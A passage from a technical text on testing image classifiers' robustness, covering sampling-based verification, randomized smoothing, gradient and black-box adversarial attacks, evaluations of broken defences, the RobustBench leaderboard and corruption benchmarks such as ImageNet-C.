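The obvious method is to estimate the rate to within the tolerance and compare it with the limit. By their formula, this takes more than 12·ln(1/δ)/η² draws, which is 55 million for η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. PROVERO avoids most of these draws by first testing whether the rate is far below or far above the limit, which takes fewer draws. If neither test is decisive, it halves the gap and tests again. With a limit of 0.1 and a true rate of 0.3, it needs 4,246 draws. The number of draws approaches that of plain estimation only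 when the true rate is very close to the limit.

Baluta and colleagues ran PROVERO on 38 networks, five of which were classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with between 15 and 50 million hidden units. On those five, PROVERO gave a definite answer in more than 98% of cases, within 2,000 seconds per image. The verifier ERAN timed out on all five, but it was attempting a full proof, which is harder.

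In one series of tests on digit classifiers, the limit was 0.0001 and the tolerance 0.001, so a "yes" from PROVERO excluded only failure rates above 0.0011. About 4,200 consecutive passes would exclude the same rates with the same 99% confidence, but PROVERO used about 80,000 draws on average. The extra draws support the other guarantee, that a network within the limit is unlikely to be rejected. Requiring 4,200 consecutive passes would reject about a third of the networks whose failure rate is exactly the permitted 0.0001.

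At these settings, PROVERO would almost certainly return "no" for the two-input network with c = 1.99, whose failure rate is 0.25%. At θ = η = 0.01, which Baluta and colleagues also used, it would almost certainly return "yes" for the same network. Both results would be correct, and the counterexample at (1, 0) exists in both cases.

For each image, they also compared the largest radius at which PROVERO still put the failure rate below one in a thousand with the smallest radius at which PGD, a standard gradient attack, succeeded. The correlation averaged 0.86 across networks, with 25 images per network. On a given network, images that withstand larger random changes therefore tend to withstand larger attacks. This helps rank images but not judge how close the counterexamples are. For the linear score, the two radii would be perfectly correlated but still differ by a factor of about 31.

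### Probabilities from a verifier's bounds

One can also obtain a bound on the failure rate without drawing any samples. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, start from a verifier that finds a linear function lying below the margin everywhere in the ball:

margin(x) ≥ Σ aᵢxᵢ + d

Here the aᵢ are fixed weights and d is a constant. When the pixel changes are random and independent, the distribution of a weighted sum is far easier to work out than that of a network's output. Suppose the changes never exceed ε and are symmetric, meaning that a change up is as likely as an equal change down. With m for the value of the linear function at the original image, and m at least zero, Weng and colleagues obtain

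probability of a positive margin ≥ 1 − exp(−m² / (2ε² · Σaᵢ²))

The formula's bound has no confidence level because it doesn't rely on a sample. It also holds for every symmetric, independent distribution inside the ball, while a sampling bound holds only for the distribution the tester drew from. This generality makes the formula's bound looser. For the linear score with a margin of ten uniform standard deviations, it limits the failure rate to about 6 × 10^−8, although the true rate under uniform noise is around 10^−23.

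The two-input example gives a much weaker guarantee because there is little cancellation with so few inputs. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is never more than z/2 + 1. Applying this to both hidden units with c = 2.5 gives margin ≥ 0.5 − x1. This lower bound is positive when x1 is below 0.5, so a uniform neighbour passes with probability at least 75%. The general formula guarantees only 12%. In fact every neighbour passes, and the 75% guarantee falls short of 100% only because the linear bound is loose.

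Weng and colleagues compared the largest radius they could certify for all neighbours with the largest they could certify for 99.99% of them. They averaged each radius over ten images.

| Network | Radius, every neighbour | Radius, 99.99% of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers of 1,024 units | 0.0316 | 0.0556 |
| Digits, 4 layers of 1,024 units | 0.0096 | 0.0129 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 units | 0.0023 | 0.0026 |

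The gain shrinks as the networks get deeper. The 99.99% is the share of random neighbours on which a network must not fail, although Weng and colleagues call it a confidence level. A network that meets it may fail on one draw in 10,000.

Weng and colleagues also treat Gaussian noise, where each change follows a bell curve. The guarantee is less secure here because a bell curve has no outer limit, while the verifier's linear bound holds only inside the ball. They therefore keep each pixel's standard deviation to at most a third of the radius, so that the pixel stays within range at least 99.7% of the time. But a digit image has 784 pixels, and if they vary independently at the largest permitted standard deviation, all of them stay within range only about 12% of the time.

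More recent tools combine a verifier's bounds with sampling. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) draws neighbours uniformly and uses them to estimate the range of values that can occur inside the network. A verifier then works with these estimated ranges, which are narrower than the ones it could prove. The result holds for at least a chosen fraction of the neighbourhood, with a confidence that the user chooses. When such a tool reports "verified", there may still be counterexamples in the rest of the neighbourhood, so an engineer has to look up the fraction.

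Conformal methods use sampling to predict a range for the network's outputs. The user draws a calibration set from a stated distribution, scores each output by how unusual it is, and takes a value near the top of the sorted scores as a cut-off. A new output is then unlikely to score above the cut-off, provided its input comes from the same distribution. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) applies conformal inference to segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel in an image. It describes how to turn the cut-off into a box of output values that contains a new output with a stated probability.

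When the cut-off is the most extreme score in the set, the arithmetic is the same as for n passes. Suppose a tester records the lowest margin among 1,000 uniform neighbours. With 95% confidence, the probability that another uniform neighbour has at least that margin is 99.7% or more. In the two-input example with c = 2.5, the lowest margin would typically be about 0.503, and the true minimum is 0.5. For the linear score on 3,072 values, the lowest margin would be about three standard deviations below the original margin, while the true minimum is 96 standard deviations below it.

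### Randomized smoothing

All these methods leave the network as it is, and none of them, on its own, rules out a counterexample. Randomized smoothing gets from sampling to a statement about every neighbour, but to do so it replaces the classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier that takes a majority vote among noisy copies of the picture. To classify and certify an image, their program does the following:

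1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ independently to every pixel value, run the original network on the noisy copy, and count its answer as one vote.
2. Collect a small number of votes, such as 100, and take the most common class as the candidate.
3. Collect a much larger number of fresh votes, such as 100,000, and compute a lower confidence bound p on the candidate's true share of the vote.
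4. If p is above one half, return the candidate together with a certified Euclidean radius of σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ(z) is the probability that a value drawn from a standard bell curve is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.975) is 1.96. The voting classifier's answer cannot change within the certified radius.

The reason is that moving the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it. The old and new clouds overlap, so the vote can't change abruptly. Cohen and colleagues asked which network, among all those that give the candidate a vote share of p, would lose the most votes when the image moves by a distance r. It turns out to be one with a straight boundary between the classes, at right angles to the movement. For that network the share falls to

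Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

This stays above one half as long as r is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Any other network with the same vote share loses no more votes, so the radius holds for it too. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote share alone. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, but still rates this line of analysis as the best-performing way to derive such certificates.

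Suppose all 100,000 votes agree. At 99.9% confidence, the true share is at least 0.001^(1/100000) = 0.99993, by the same reasoning as for n passes without a failure. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is 3.81, the certified radius is 3.81σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25. Adding votes increases the radius very little. A radius of 4σ requires about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ requires about 24 million.

For the two-input network, the vote share can be calculated exactly. With σ = 0.5 and the image at (0, 0), noise leads to a wrong answer 2.5% of the time when c = 1.99, which gives a certified radius of 0.978. (Some noisy copies fall outside the square, where the same formula for the margin applies.) This radius is only slightly smaller than the distance to the original network's nearest counterexample, 0.995. When c = 2.5, every point in the square passes, but the certificate does not cover the whole square, because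 the certified radius is 1.245 and the corners are 1.414 from the centre.

The mismatch between a disc and a square grows with the number of pixels. For a CIFAR-10 image, a Euclidean ball of radius 0.95 contains the maximum-change ball of radius 0.95/√3072, about 4.4/255. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a Euclidean radius of 1.0 guarantees robustness only to a maximum change of 0.66/255, which is less than the smallest possible change to a stored value.

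### What the certificate covers, and what it costs

The certificate applies to the voting classifier, not to the base network that supplies the votes. If the base network misclassifies a tiny region right next to the image, the noise rarely lands there, so the vote is nearly unanimous and the certified radius is large despite those failures. An engineer who certifies the voting classifier but deploys the base network therefore has no guarantee for it. Baluta and colleagues point out that, for smoothing, a base network that rarely fails under noise is better than one whose nearest counterexample is farther away.

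The certificate also comes with a confidence level. Li and colleagues class smoothing as probabilistic verification, which has a small, fixed probability of certifying an input that is not robust. If that probability is 0.1% per image, up to ten false certificates would be unsurprising among the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. But smoothing works with very large networks. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, only smoothing methods had scaled to full ImageNet, while deterministic verifiers had scaled only as far as Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version.

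The main drawback is slowness at run time, because every classification takes many passes through the network. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image and 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image. Fewer votes are enough if the system only has to classify the image, without computing a radius. With 100 votes they classified an ImageNet image in 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 1,000 votes it abstained on 4%, and with 10,000 on 1%. An attacker can force the program to abstain by choosing a neighbour near the edge of the certified ball, where the vote is almost tied.

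Smoothing also lowers accuracy. A network trained without heavy noise may classify very noisy images badly, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. A larger σ allows larger radii but hides more of the picture. On ImageNet, σ = 0.25 gave an ordinary accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. With σ = 1.0, the ordinary accuracy was 44% and the certified accuracy at radius 3.0 was 12%.

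Cohen and colleagues use one value of σ for all images. Their proof depends on this because it compares two noise clouds of the same width. If σ depended on the image, a neighbour could get a different σ and the comparison would no longer hold. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) is part of a line of research on replacing the single global noise level.

Other recent work tries to avoid the large number of votes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation. It approximates the network near the image by a linear function, works out how noise would spread through that function, and derives the vote shares from the result. It reports certification nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing, and the following certified accuracies on CIFAR-10:

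| Radius (total change) | Best earlier method in the comparison | Laplace-bridged smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.8% | 84.3% |
| 1.0 | 59.4% | 82.0% |
| 2.0 | 43.7% | 78.4% |
| 3.0 | 29.2% | 76.1% |

These radii limit the total change, summed over all pixel values. A total of 0.5 allows one stored value to move by 127 steps, or 127 values to move by one step each. Every image within a total change of 0.5 is also within a Euclidean distance of 0.5, but the reverse is not true, so this kind of certificate is weaker than a Euclidean one with the same radius. The earlier methods in the comparison date from 2019 and 2020.

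The gains are large enough to call for an independent check. The earlier method loses 41 percentage points between the smallest and the largest radius, while the new one loses only eight. Cohen and colleagues derive their guarantee from the real network's votes, so their theorem needs no assumption about that network. A calculation on a linear approximation carries the same guarantee only if it accounts for the approximation's error. Running a strong attack against the voting classifier inside the claimed radii would be a useful test, since a counterexample there would show that the certificate was wrong.

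## Searching for the neighbour most likely to fail

The effects of random changes to thousands of pixel values mostly cancel out, so random draws rarely find the few neighbours on which a network fails. An attack uses information from the network to choose which neighbour to try next. Most attacks compute the gradient of a loss, L, a quantity chosen to rise as the network gets closer to a wrong answer. The gradient lists how fast L rises as each pixel value increases. The simplest loss is the margin with its sign reversed.

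### One step along the gradient

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel value by the full radius in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L(x))

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient at the original image, and sign turns each entry into +1, −1 or 0. The tester sets any values below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1, then runs the network on x′.

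If the loss were exactly linear, no neighbour in the maximum-change ball would have a higher loss than x′. For the linear score on 3,072 pixel values, a single step reaches the worst neighbour by darkening every pixel by ε. Real networks are close enough to linear for the method to work surprisingly often. One network in the 2014 paper misclassified 89.4% of the pictures altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

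But the gradient at the original image may not accurately predict how the loss changes a full ε away. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, warns against using the method as the only attack, because many defences stop it almost completely without being robust.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give the standard form:

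1. Start at a random point x₀ in the neighbourhood.
2. Move to xₖ₊₁ = Proj(xₖ + α·sign(∇L(xₖ))), where α is the step size.
3. Repeat step 2 a set number of times. Any misclassified point along the way is a counterexample.
4. If there is none, restart from a new random point.

Proj moves a point that has left the neighbourhood to the nearest point inside it. In a maximum-change ball, it clips each value to within ε of the original. For a Euclidean ball, the tester replaces the sign of the gradient with the gradient scaled to length one.

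The two-input example with c = 1.99 shows what can happen. The table follows three starting points with α = 0.25.

| Step | Start A | Margin | Start B | Margin | Start C | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.30, 0.10) | 1.39 | (0.20, −0.50) | 1.29 | (−0.60, 0.20) | 1.99 |
| 1 | (0.55, 0.10) | 0.89 | (0.45, −0.75) | 0.79 | (−0.60, 0.20) | 1.99 |
| 2 | (0.80, 0.10) | 0.39 | (0.70, −1.00) | 0.29 | (−0.60, 0.20) | 1.99 |
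| 3 | (1.00, 0.10) | −0.01 | (0.95, −1.00) | 0.04 | (−0.60, 0.20) | 1.99 |
| 4 | found | | (1.00, −1.00) | −0.01 | (−0.60, 0.20) | 1.99 |

At A, both hidden units are active, so the margin falls fastest as x1 increases. At B, only one unit is active, and the search moves diagonally to the bottom edge and then along it to the corner. At C, both units are inactive, so small changes to either input leave the margin at 1.99. The gradient is therefore zero, and the search never moves.

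The same happens from any starting point where x1 is below −|x2|, a region that covers a quarter of the square. From any other starting point, the search finds a counterexample within eight steps. The probability that five random starts all fail is therefore (1/4)^5 = 1/1,024. Those five starts take at most 40 gradient computations, whereas uniform random draws need about 1,200 runs of the network for a 95% chance of finding a counterexample.

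A tester who always starts from the original image, (0, 0), finds nothing, however many steps the search takes. ReLU's slope is undefined at zero, and common software sets it to 0 there, so the gradient at the original image is also zero. Researchers call this gradient masking, because the network has counterexamples but its gradients don't lead to them. The tester gets the same result for the robust network with c = 2.5.

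### Loss, step size and restarts

PGD is usually run with the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the network's probability for the correct class. The network computes the probabilities by exponentiating the class scores and dividing each exponential by the sum of them all. When p is extremely close to 1, the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

Multiplying both scores in the two-input example by 1,000 doesn't change the predicted class for any input. But the margin at (0.5, 0.5) becomes 990, so the wrong class gets a probability of e^−990, which the computer stores as 0. In 32-bit arithmetic, PGD with cross-entropy can then move from only about 3% of random starts.

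Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this effect in a published CIFAR-10 network. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and dividing its scores by a constant was enough to make PGD far more effective. They proposed a loss that is unaffected by such scaling:

L = −margin / (highest score − third-highest score)

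If a classifier gives an image of a truck scores of 4.1 for "truck", 3.6 for "automobile" and 1.6 for the next class, this ratio loss is −0.5/2.5 = −0.2. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 doesn't change the loss.

If the steps are too short, the search may not get far enough. With α = 0.01, fifty steps take start A only to (0.80, 0.10), where the margin is still 0.39. Steps that are too long can jump back and forth across the best point. Croce and Hein's variant, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.

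On 43 networks, Auto-PGD lowered average robust accuracy more than the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD did. With cross-entropy, the average was 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the best fixed-step version. With the ratio loss, the averages were 48.53% and 50.47%. Switching from cross-entropy to the ratio loss thus lowered the average by four to six percentage points, and adjusting the step size automatically lowered it by one or two.

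Running an attack for more steps is no substitute for restarting it from more random points. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) describes a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy under attack fell only from 57.4% to 57.2% when the attack took 100 steps without restarts. An outside evaluator who added 1,000 random restarts to the 100 steps brought it down to 52.9%. That figure comes from a sample of 1,000 images, so its sampling error is about three points, which is less than the drop. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), using three random starts per image raised PGD's success rate on four image collections but did not change the result of the comparison between two network designs.

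A tester can also search for a neighbour that the classifier assigns to a particular wrong class. For one CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's study, searching with the ratio loss and five restarts left 48.41% of images correctly classified, while targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn left 35.93%.

### Search without gradients

Black-box attacks use only the network's outputs. Some estimate the gradient by changing an input slightly and comparing the scores. At the centre of the two-input example, this works where the ordinary gradient fails. Raising x1 by a small amount h lowers the margin by 2h, while lowering x1 leaves the margin unchanged, so the estimated slope is not zero and the search moves towards (1, 0). In the interior of the flat quarter, small changes don't affect the margin, so the estimated gradient is still zero.

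Square Attack proposes random changes and keeps those that bring the network closer to a wrong answer, without estimating gradients. Because a proposed change can be large, the search can jump out of a flat region. The Boundary Attack needs only the output class. It moves along the border between right and wrong answers towards the original image, but it has to run the network many more times.

Testers can also build counterexamples on a similar network and try them on the network under test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends these transfer attacks to deal with gradient masking, because the search doesn't need the tested network's gradients.

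### What AutoAttack combines

Croce and Hein combined four attacks, with all settings fixed in advance, into the AutoAttack ensemble that Melis and colleagues used for their upper bounds:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, from one start
- Auto-PGD with the ratio loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB, also aimed at nine classes
- Square Attack, with 5,000 runs of the network

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) introduced FAB, which looks for the closest counterexample instead of any counterexample within a fixed radius. The gradient attacks take 100 steps per run, and an image that survives the whole ensemble has withstood 1,900 gradient steps and the 5,000 black-box runs. A success by any of the four attacks counts against the network.

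Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published papers. For all but one network, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had claimed. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original evaluation's, which had used 180 restarts. The table shows the accuracy of four of the CIFAR-10 networks under each attack, at a radius of about 8/255.

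| Network | No attack | Claimed | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| B | 92.82% | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| C | 93.52% | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| D | 79.28% | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

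Network A comes from a well-known version of adversarial training, which trains the network on counterexamples that PGD finds. Its score is nearly the same under every gradient attack. Network C looks almost immune to Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but has no robustness against the ratio loss. Network D keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the others to zero, so tiny input changes make its class scores jump. Its gradients are therefore useless, and the black-box search works best. A tester who ran only one of the four attacks could have been wrong by up to 89 points.

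### Defences that only hid the gradient

Some defences mask gradients by design. Suppose an engineer tries to protect the two-input network by rounding both inputs to the nearest 0.1. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so PGD never moves and finds a counterexample only if it starts on one. But the defence makes the network worse, because every x1 from 0.95 upwards now rounds to 1, which increases the failing share of the square from 0.25% to 2.5%.

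Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) got around such defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They run the real defence forwards, but when they compute the gradient, they replace any part that has no useful gradient with a smooth function that behaves similarly. For rounding, they could compute the gradient as if the output equalled the input. PGD can then move across the square as before. If a defence alters its input at random, they average the gradient over many random alterations. If a defence first runs an optimisation loop on the picture, gradients can vanish or explode when computed back through the loop. An attacker can avoid this by searching over pictures that the loop would leave unchanged.

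Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They excluded defences that came with proofs. All nine were presented as robust even to an attacker who knows the network's weights. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. The table compares some of the reported accuracies under attack with the accuracies under the new attacks.

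| Defence | Reported | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding: each pixel value becomes a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Compression, cropping or rebuilding from clean patches | over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend: a generative model makes the picture more typical | 46% | 9% |

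Ordinary adversarial training, also among the nine, kept 47% accuracy at the radius used to test thermometer encoding. Adding thermometer encoding had therefore made adversarial training less effective, probably because the network had trained against a weak attack. The designers' own results had suggested this weakness, since counterexamples transferred from another network cut accuracy to 67%, while their direct attack, which had full access to the defence, cut it only to 80%.

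After 2018, researchers increasingly tested their defences with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that close to zero researchers did this in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and, without new technical tools, reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below what had been claimed. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own, or had chosen a loss that could rise without bringing the network closer to a mistake.

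In all but one case, the defence's designers acknowledged that the attack worked. The result shows that an adaptive attack by a defence's own designers is weak evidence that the defence works if nobody else has tried to break it. It doesn't mean that every published defence fails, because Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen to illustrate different ideas.

### The RobustBench leaderboard

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard that tests defences with the same attack at the same radius. It uses AutoAttack with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. To keep the scores reliable, it excludes networks that generally have zero gradients, give random answers, or run an optimisation loop on each input. AutoAttack also flags results that look unreliable, and the leaderboard records any lower accuracy that an outside attack achieves.

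A March 2021 entry led the CIFAR-10 list in the RobustBench paper, with a best known robust accuracy of 66.56%. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a page of benchmark results, ranks a 2023 network by Peng and colleagues first, with 71.1%, also at 8/255, ahead of another 2023 network with 70.7%. CodeSOTA dates its entries 2026 but lists only three, so RobustBench may contain higher scores. A better attack could lower any of these figures.

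AutoAttack remains in common use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, describes it as a popular benchmark and applies it to 1,024 images per network. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that a simple detector can spot changes as large as 8/255, so such attacks would rarely succeed in practice. That may be true when the attacker ignores the detector, but an attacker can target the detector too. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented many detectors by making the network's internal representation of the altered picture resemble that of an ordinary picture from another class. Detection also doesn't affect whether the classifier itself is locally robust.

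### Automating attacks on new defences

AutoAttack runs automatically, but it doesn't adapt its strategy to each defence. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody can automate such adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences they studied. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested whether language models could do part of this work. They built agents (language models that can write code, run it and react to the results) and gave them published defences to break.

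The benchmark has 51 implementations of real defences from 46 papers, and 24 tidier ones written as course exercises. For each, an agent has to alter 1,000 images within a fixed radius. Carlini and colleagues counted a defence as broken if the attack cut its accuracy by more than half. They led the agents through four stages: run the defence, make it differentiable, try a single gradient-sign step, and extend that to PGD.

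The most successful agent on the real defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of the 51 defences, it completed the first stage for 31, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11, so it broke about a fifth of them. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 18 of the 24 exercises but far fewer real defences (the paper gives both six and nine). Much of the difficulty was in the code. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. When an agent got as far as a gradient-sign step and then failed, it was usually because it couldn't repair a masked gradient.

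Carlini and colleagues tested models released in 2024 and early 2025, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do. Even so, 11 successes show that part of the work can be automated, for $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence, since the agent may never have got the defence to run. Carlini and colleagues also caution against treating a success as conclusive about a defence, because they may have simplified the defence or chosen poor settings.

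Even an established attack can fail if its implementation is faulty. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that robustness tests often rely on unverified implementations and unequal computing budgets. Their AttackBench framework ranks existing implementations under the same conditions, so testers can choose one that is known to work.

### Checks that expose a weak attack

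A tester can detect many failed searches by comparing attack results with one another. Athalye and colleagues and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommend several such checks:

- **More steps should not lower the success rate.** If PGD does worse than a single gradient-sign step, it is probably stuck. If doubling the number of steps still raises the success rate, the search needed more steps.
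- **A larger radius should raise the success rate, and a huge one should defeat every image.** At ε = 128/255, all pictures share one neighbour, a uniform grey. A classifier gives that grey picture a single class, so on CIFAR-10, with ten equally common classes, true robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. A higher figure means that the attack has failed.
- **Black-box search should not beat gradient search**, either on average or on more than a few individual images. Nor should transferred counterexamples or random draws.
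- **The same attack should succeed on a similar network without the defence.** If it doesn't, the attack program may have a bug.

Sabre, a defence published in 2024 that filters pictures before classifying them, failed the first of these checks. According to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), the original evaluation reported higher accuracy under 100 steps of PGD than under one gradient-sign step. It also reported 30% accuracy for a standard adversarially trained network at a radius where earlier work had found over 90%. Nobody had tried a black-box or adaptive attack. Correcting one line of code broke the defence.

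A network can pass one check and fail another. On the two-input network with c = 1.99, PGD started from the centre finds no misclassified neighbour after one step or after a thousand, so the network passes the check that adding steps doesn't lower the success rate. But PGD still finds none when the radius grows from 1 to 100, where a working attack on this network would find one. Black-box search from the centre succeeds at once, which also shows that PGD is missing failures.

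A defence can fail a check and still have some value. On all nine handwritten-digit networks in Croce and Hein's main comparison, Square Attack did at least as well as the best gradient attack. On the digit network trained with the same method as network A, Square Attack left 88.56% of images correctly classified, compared with 90.57% for the best gradient attack. The gradient attacks had missed some counterexamples, but the network still resisted most attempts. Conversely, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy its whole checklist.

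### What a failed search establishes

If an attack finds no counterexample, that shows only that this search, with these settings and this limit on computation, did not find one. It does not give a probability of failure. The bound of 3/n applies to independent draws from a stated distribution, whereas each point in a PGD run depends on the one before, so a search that takes 1,900 steps without success does not show that fewer than 3 in 1,900 neighbours fail.

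If 1,000 independent random restarts all fail, the tester can say with 95% confidence that another restart has at most a 0.3% chance of succeeding. This limit applies only to the search's success rate, because a blind search can fail every time on a network with many counterexamples. The figure of one in 1,024 for the two-input network came from knowing exactly where its gradient is zero, which nobody knows for a large classifier. Verifiers sometimes find counterexamples that attacks have missed. For others to judge or repeat a failed search, a tester has to report the neighbourhood, the loss, the step size, the number of steps and restarts, and the results of the checks along with the final percentage.

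## Testing with realistic image changes and coverage measures

Attackers search for the neighbour most likely to make a classifier fail, but fog, motion, poor light and compression alter more of the images that reach a working camera system than attackers do. To measure how often a classifier fails on such images, engineers run it on collections of realistically altered images, and some also use programs to generate new ones.

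### Building and scoring a corruption suite

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created a suite called ImageNet-C from the validation images of ImageNet. They programmed 15 corruptions:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
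- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption has five severity levels, which gives 75 altered versions of every image. The programs that apply the corruptions add some random variation, so the fog, for example, differs from image to image.

Some corruptions are much harder than others. To put them on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. With E₁ to E₅ for the network's error rates at the five severities and A₁ to A₅ for AlexNet's, the corruption error is

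CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

If a network's error rates on fog average 48% and AlexNet's average 64%, the corruption error for fog is 75%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over all 15 corruptions. The relative mCE subtracts each network's error rate on clean images first, so it measures how much the corruptions reduce accuracy. Lower is better for both scores.

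The scores from 2019 are now history, but they show why the two measures can disagree:

| Network | Error on clean images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

ResNet-50 made far fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but only because its error rate on clean images was much lower. The corruptions reduced its accuracy slightly more than they reduced AlexNet's. DenseNet-121 did worse than ResNet-50 on clean images but better on corrupted ones, so accuracy on clean images does not reliably predict accuracy on corrupted ones.

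Researchers still use the suite and its scoring. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its network, trained without labels, had the best ImageNet-C robustness in its comparison. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) computes an mCE over 49 corruptions for models that answer questions about pictures. The ranking again depends on the score. The Qwen models tend to have a low mCE, while InternVL3.5 has a higher one but loses less of the accuracy it gains from seeing the picture. These mCE values use a different reference and different corruptions, so they aren't comparable with the table above.

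### What a corruption score estimates

The mCE averages the errors for all corruptions with equal weight. Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of corruption robustness weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the real world, but nobody knows those frequencies for cameras in general. An engineer whose camera produces images with motion blur every day but never with snow should weight the separate corruption errors accordingly.

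The score also covers only the corruptions in the suite. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C contains three kinds of noise and four of blur, but no occlusions, shifts or rotations. Accuracy on one corruption can be a poor guide to accuracy on another. *Later Is Better* (2026) tested DeiT-S, a small classifier modified to save computation, on a newer suite of ten other corruptions. At the highest severity, one version classified 66.4% of images correctly under "brownish noise", 31.4% under sine waves and 18.7% under "inverse sparkles". With 5,000 images, sampling error is at most about 1.4 percentage points, so chance can't explain these gaps.

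A good score at the tested severities also doesn't limit the failures at stronger ones. Suppose a suite for the two-input example brightens both inputs by 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The network with c = 1.99 passes all five tests, although it fails once the brightening exceeds 0.995. In this network the margin falls steadily as the inputs get brighter, so there can't be a failure between two passes. In a large network the margin may not fall steadily, so there could be. A network that passes under one fog cloud could also fail under a different cloud of the same severity.

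A network trained on the suite's own corruptions gets a score that overstates how well it copes with new ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage such training and supply four extra corruptions that developers can use for tuning.

### Small steps and video frames

Hendrycks and Dietterich also built ImageNet-P, in which each image starts a sequence of more than 30 frames. The sequences use ten kinds of gradual change, such as sliding the picture by one pixel per frame. The flip probability is the share of consecutive frame pairs in which the network's answer changes. For noise, they compare each frame with the clean image instead. ResNet-18 had a flip probability of 15.6% when the picture slowly changed in scale. A deep network's answer can therefore switch back and forth within a range of mild changes.

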